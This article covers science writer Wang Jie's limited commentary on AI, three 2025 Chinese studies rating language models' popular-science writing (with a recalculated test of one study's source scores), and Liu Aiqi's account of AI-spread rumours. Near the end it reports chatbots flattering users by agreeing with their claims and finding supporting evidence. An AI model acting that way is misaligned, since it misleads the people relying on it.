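# Wang Jie's commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

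## Who Wang Jie is and what he said about AI in 2022 and 2023

Wang Jie (汪诘) is a Chinese science writer, podcaster and film director. His podcasts appear under the name Science Has Stories (科学有故事). One of the series, Wang Jie on the Scientific Spirit (汪诘谈科学精神), has an August 2023 episode with "artificial intelligence" in its title. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets it write and answer questions.

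Wang started writing about science in 2011, in his spare time, while running an English education firm. He posted articles on blogs and forums, and by 2017 he was earning enough to quit and become a full-time author and podcaster. This is his own account, from Sixth Tone's *The Truth is Out There* (2020). In 2019 he put a few million yuan of his own into "Seek Out Natural Mysteries", a ten-part series on puzzles from the origin of life to ball lightning, and the first science documentary he had hosted. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, prints his name only in Latin letters, and the common names 王杰 and 王洁 are spelled the same way. He appears to be 汪诘, because the series title matches 寻秘自然, the name under which 汪诘 still makes films, and the two careers are consistent.

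The fifth of his science films, *寻秘自然：生命密码* ("Seek Out Natural Mysteries: The Code of Life"), is about genetics. In *藏在“糖果工厂”的思考，科普电影可以这样做*, an essay on making the film, Wang (2026) describes turning the inside of a cell into a candy factory, with DNA as a ladder of fruit sweets. The film also contains a short science-fiction drama about parents who must decide whether to have an embryo's genes edited. The child may develop a hereditary disease without the editing, but the procedure carries risks that nobody yet understands. "Gene hackers" also tempt the parents with a cleverer, stronger child. Wang wanted schoolchildren to work out what they would do rather than be lectured that embryo editing is dangerous. The essay is about biology and film-making throughout, so it would be a stretch to infer a view of AI from it.

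In a companion column, Yin Chuanhong (尹传红) recalls meeting Wang more than ten years earlier, when Wang had just written the popular-science bestseller *时间的形状：相对论史话* ("The Shape of Time: A History of Relativity"). Yin also reports that Wang has believed since his first, self-funded video that spreading the scientific spirit matters more than spreading scientific knowledge. Wang belongs to the China Science Writers Association. There is no mention of training or work in computing in the essay, the column or the Sixth Tone piece, so he appears to approach AI as a popularizer, not a specialist.

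The August 2023 episode of 科学有故事 is *66-我仿佛回到了 1997 年,AI 打开新世界* (2023), roughly "I feel as if I were back in 1997: AI opens a new world". It came out on 2 August and runs for 33 minutes and 36 seconds. Its listing in an online podcast directory has no summary or transcript, so it gives no evidence of which AI tools Wang had tried, what impressed him or what went wrong. It is unclear whether he discussed ChatGPT or GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023, elsewhere that year.

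Even the year in the title is unexplained. Wang was 41 in 2019, so he turned nineteen or twenty in 1997. The obvious guess is that the year refers to the early days of the internet in China, but it could equally refer to a private memory. Checking the number of Chinese internet users in 1997 against the number of chatbot users in 2023 would therefore test a comparison that Wang may never have made.

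The listing also has no explanation by Wang of how language models work. In the standard account, a model first splits text into tokens, the units that it reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and in Chinese often one or two characters. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In 2023 Science Focus, a magazine of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, illustrated this step with an older model, GPT-2, and a list of possible next words for an unfinished sentence about the best thing about AI. In Chinese, the candidates to follow 今天天气很 ("The weather today is very") might include 好 ("good"), 热 ("hot") and 冷 ("cold"), with invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A program that always picks the most likely token will write 好, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will write 好 about six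 times in ten and 冷 about once. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probabilities come at first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan University, lists two further stages for ChatGPT: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and a stage based on rewards. The second is training on human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make the model more helpful. A likely continuation can still be false, which is one reason models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

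## His views on later models, hype, jobs and schools

Searches for Wang Jie's name with ChatGPT, DeepSeek (a Chinese AI lab and its models), Sora (OpenAI's video generator) and AI in general turn up no statement by him about any model since January 2024. His only known commentary on AI is still the August 2023 episode of 科学有故事. His views on AI hype, the future of work and how schools should respond are therefore unknown, and so is whether he has changed his mind. He works largely in audio and film, which text searches cover badly, so he may well have said more.

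That leaves no forecast of his to check against events, but his own trade, science writing, has changed a lot. In November 2026 the newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) reported in *AI时代，如何讲好科普故事* that many popular-science authors now have AI write a passage first. AI can also build the outline and polish a draft until it looks quite respectable. Three studies in a 2025 issue of the Chinese journal *Studies on Science Popularization* (科普研究) tried to measure whether the results are any good.

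### How well language models write popular science

The result most favourable to the models comes from Beihang University in Beijing. In *Evaluation on Science Popularization Writing Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, He Hongpeng, Zhang Yaxin and Zhang Likai (2025) compared human writing on microbiology with texts by DeepSeek, ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot (文心一言), the chatbot of China's Baidu. They used both an initial prompt and what they call a deep prompt. Evaluators judged the texts on readability, engagement, scientific accuracy and effectiveness in dissemination.

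ChatGPT's overall scores did not differ significantly from the human author's with either prompt, and its deep-prompt version was significantly more readable. DeepSeek's deep-prompt version beat the human text on engagement and dissemination. The evaluators could hardly tell who had written what: they correctly identified the AI texts in less than 55% of cases and tended to credit high-scoring texts to people. He and colleagues call for more research on this tendency, which seems to be what they mean by "Hallucination of Human's Ability".

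He and colleagues conclude that generative AI could substitute for human popularizers, but they propose that people and models write together. Their data support the proposal better than the conclusion. The models did clearly better than people when given the deep prompt, so whoever wrote that prompt deserves some of the credit. The difference in overall score was not significant, but this doesn't establish that models and people are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real gap.

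Microbiology is also a fairly easy subject for a language model, because people have been explaining it in print for a very long time. Wang Cong (王聪), whose surname is a different character from Wang Jie's, led a study of how models handle a harder subject, results so new that the web has little about them (Wang Cong, Lu Yuanfangzhou and He Caini, 2025, *生成式人工智能科普前沿科学成果的特点研究*). The study used all 24 reports on new chemistry research that the newspaper China Science Daily (中国科学报) published in December 2024. The topics included a carbon-14 diamond battery, a new way to extract uranium from seawater and the cause of haze in northern China.

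They then gave each topic to five Chinese chatbots: iFlytek's Spark, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao. They used the same prompt every time, presenting the user as a newspaper reporter and requesting a popular-science report for the general public with a list of reference articles. This produced 120 machine-written texts to compare with the 24 human ones.

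To assess rigour, chemistry researchers checked each text against the original paper or the project's documents. They rated a text "high" if it had no scientific inaccuracies and "low" if it had any. Of the newspaper's 24 reports, 17 had no inaccuracies (an average score of 0.71), compared with 90 of the models' 120 texts (0.75). The difference was not significant (p = 0.674).

Twenty-four topics are too few to show that the models were as accurate as the journalists. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 24-point advantage for the models to a 16-point advantage for the newspaper, so there could be a fairly large gap in either direction. The scoring also counts a missing subscript in a chemical formula as heavily as an invented cause, and the models made both kinds of mistake. One text described cracking, which breaks large molecules into smaller ones, as distillation, which separates a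 mixture by boiling. Others named the wrong journal or credited a paper with another paper's conclusions. Wang Cong and colleagues found that translation and notation accounted for more of the errors than seriously misleading content, and that the newspaper's reports had the same kinds of problem.

A bigger problem with the design is that the models' reference lists frequently included China Science Daily itself. If a model could read the newspaper's report on a discovery before writing its own, its accuracy was partly the reporter's. The study was meant to test models on topics with little existing text, but for at least some of the topics the most useful text was already available. Wang Cong and colleagues infer from the rigour scores that models that do this well on new research should do better still on familiar science, and that fears about misinformation may be exaggerated. That inference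 is shaky if the models were partly paraphrasing a competent journalist.

The published finding on sources is wrong. The coders rated each text's sources on a scale from 1 (general news portals and personal blogs) to 7 (the original research paper). The newspaper averaged 5.83 and the models 2.65, yet Wang Cong and colleagues report no significant difference, citing p = 0.127. That p-value is for the correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures whether the models scored high on the same topics as the newspaper, not whether one average is higher than the other.

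The published numbers are enough to run the missing test. A paired t-test divides the average difference, here 3.18 points, by its standard error. The two standard deviations are 2.665 and 0.575 and the correlation is 0.321, so the standard error is

√(2.665² + 0.575² − 2 × 0.321 × 2.665 × 0.575) / √24 ≈ 0.52

and the ratio is about 6.1. With 24 topics, chance alone would produce a ratio that large less than once in ten thousand tries. The newspaper's sources were clearly better. Its mean and standard deviation are in fact exactly what twenty scores of 7 and four scores of 0 would give, so its reporters probably worked from the original paper in most cases. Only 11 of the 120 machine-written texts referred to the original paper at all.

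This matters to a reader who wants to check a claim. A text can be free of errors and still rely on a blog post, and the next text from the same blog may have errors.

The newspaper's journalists also told better stories than the models. Wang Cong and colleagues scored storytelling with a framework by the communication scholar Emma Frances Bloomfield, which covers characters, action, sequence, scope, storyteller and content. The journalists did better on characters, storyteller and sequence. The models did well on action (the steps of the research) and scope (its background in chemistry and other fields). Both scored low on content, which here means relevance to the audience's daily life. The researchers' explanation for the journalists' lead is plausible: a reporter can call the chemist and ask what went wrong, while a model has no access to that unless someone has published it.

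A program for analysing Chinese text rated the tone of every sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The newspaper's coverage of new research was already positive, averaging 0.687, and the models averaged 0.722, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Wang Cong and colleagues worry that the models' more positive tone will feed blind optimism about technology and make people less able to weigh its risks. They did not test any readers, so the size of that effect is unknown.

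The third study had a similar result on tone, using a different method. Yu Jian, Jiang Yingdi and Yang Zheng (2025), in *生成式人工智能科普内容生产的话语策略偏向研究*, had ChatGPT 4.0 and ERNIE Bot 4.0 answer 125 big scientific questions published by the journal *Science*, such as what gravity is. Two of the researchers coded the 250 answers for rhetorical strategies. They marked 55 answers as describing gains and only 10, all from ChatGPT, as describing losses.

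The two models wrote in quite different styles. ERNIE Bot used narrative in 119 of its 125 answers and expressed emotion in 70, while ChatGPT used narrative in 23 and expressed emotion in 8. Both models had to explain why life needs chirality, the property of a molecule that cannot be laid exactly over its mirror image. ERNIE Bot compared such molecules to a pair of hands and mentioned "your and my precious life", while ChatGPT gave a definition and moved on to enzymes. Yu and colleagues describe ERNIE Bot as a friend who likes to reason and ChatGPT as a cool expert.

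In earlier research that Yu and colleagues cite, scientists writing for the public mostly presented themselves as experts and amateurs mostly presented themselves as friends, while the models mixed the two roles. Of the models' 250 answers, 240 used technical terms, as an expert would, but only 45 cited an authority or evidence, compared with more than half among the scientists. Yu and colleagues admit that the earlier research used somewhat different categories and covered other topics, so the comparison between people and models is only rough.

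Of the 250 answers, three stressed the importance of scientific method. By Yin Chuanhong's account, Wang Jie has long held that spreading the scientific spirit matters more than spreading scientific knowledge. By that standard the models' answers were poor popular science, however readable they were. This is not a completely fair test, because the prompt asked only for popular-science content about each question, and a user who wanted to know how scientists know something could have asked. There is also no matching count for human writers. Still, people who type a plain question are likely to get an answer with little about how anyone found it out.

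The Beihang study and the chemistry study reach opposite conclusions about whether models could replace human popularizers. He and colleagues think they could. Wang Cong and colleagues think that models can only assist for now, partly because human reporters supply the material that the models draw on. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between the two tasks. Explaining established science requires clear prose and correct facts, both of which a model can learn from existing texts. Reporting a new discovery also requires someone to find things out. Wang Jie's best-known work, on relativity, genetics and the origin of life, mostly explains established science, which is where the models did best. His films also involve scripts, sets and actors, which none of the three studies tested.

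All of these models are now old. Yu and colleagues ran theirs in December 2024, and Wang Cong and colleagues submitted their paper in February 2025. DeepSeek alone released several versions of its V4 model between April and August 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. An estimate of errors in one text out of four is therefore probably too pessimistic for current models. The gap in sources may have narrowed too, since a model with web access can look up the original paper if its user insists, but better models alone will not produce the interviews.

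### Liu Aiqi's account

Liu Aiqi (刘艾奇) is a science writer with more than a million followers online. His audio programme, 科学大白话 ("Science in Plain Words"), has over five million plays. In September 2026, China Science Daily, the newspaper from the chemistry study, published his account of ten years alongside AI. The views in it are his own, and nothing connects them with Wang Jie.

*从清华毕业做科普10年，我如何对抗AI* (Liu, 2026) begins with a career forecast that went wrong. In 2016 Liu was about to leave Tsinghua University, where he had spent most of his degree in a structural biology laboratory. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Liu decided that AI would take over routine laboratory work, and he chose writing because it seemed hard to quantify. Six years later ChatGPT could write, and he says he felt empty and could no longer see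 what his work was for. He responded by finding a regular job at Science Popularization China (科普中国), a science outreach organisation, where he spent two and a half years producing courses on how to explain science.

Before the courses, he had worked on debunking rumours, and he says AI made rumours more common. His family's chat group filled up with long passages of nonsense that began with "AI says", and his mother-in-law's AI-written health tips regularly gave him material. He blames flattery as well as hallucination. In his experience, a chatbot rarely tells people outright that they are wrong, and instead says they have a point and then finds evidence for it.

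The three studies could not have detected this, because their prompts were neutral requests for an article, not requests to confirm a claim such as that a certain soup cures colds. Liu's evidence is anecdotal. He gives no count of rumours before and after ChatGPT, and he would see many rumours in any case because his job is to collect them.

He is also scathing about AI as a writer's tool. He says it hallucinates heavily, and more so in specialised fields, though it looks useful for finding material and drafting. This seems to conflict with the chemistry study, in which three quarters of the machine-written texts on very specialised research contained no error. But the chatbots in the study could draw on published news reports, while a writer who asks about an obscure point may be asking about something nobody has written up. One flawed text in four is also a lot for anybody who publishes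 under their own name, let alone for the bulk producers of AI-written popular science, whom Liu calls dangerous.

His complaint about motivation differs from the others because better models make the problem worse. Liu says recent models have improved far beyond what he expected, and that this has made him more anxious. He still left his job to write independently again. He says he is not running away from the technology, and that writing in what may be humanity's last creative age is rather romantic. But he had a large audience to return to, and a beginner competing with free machine-written articles from the start might find it less romantic.
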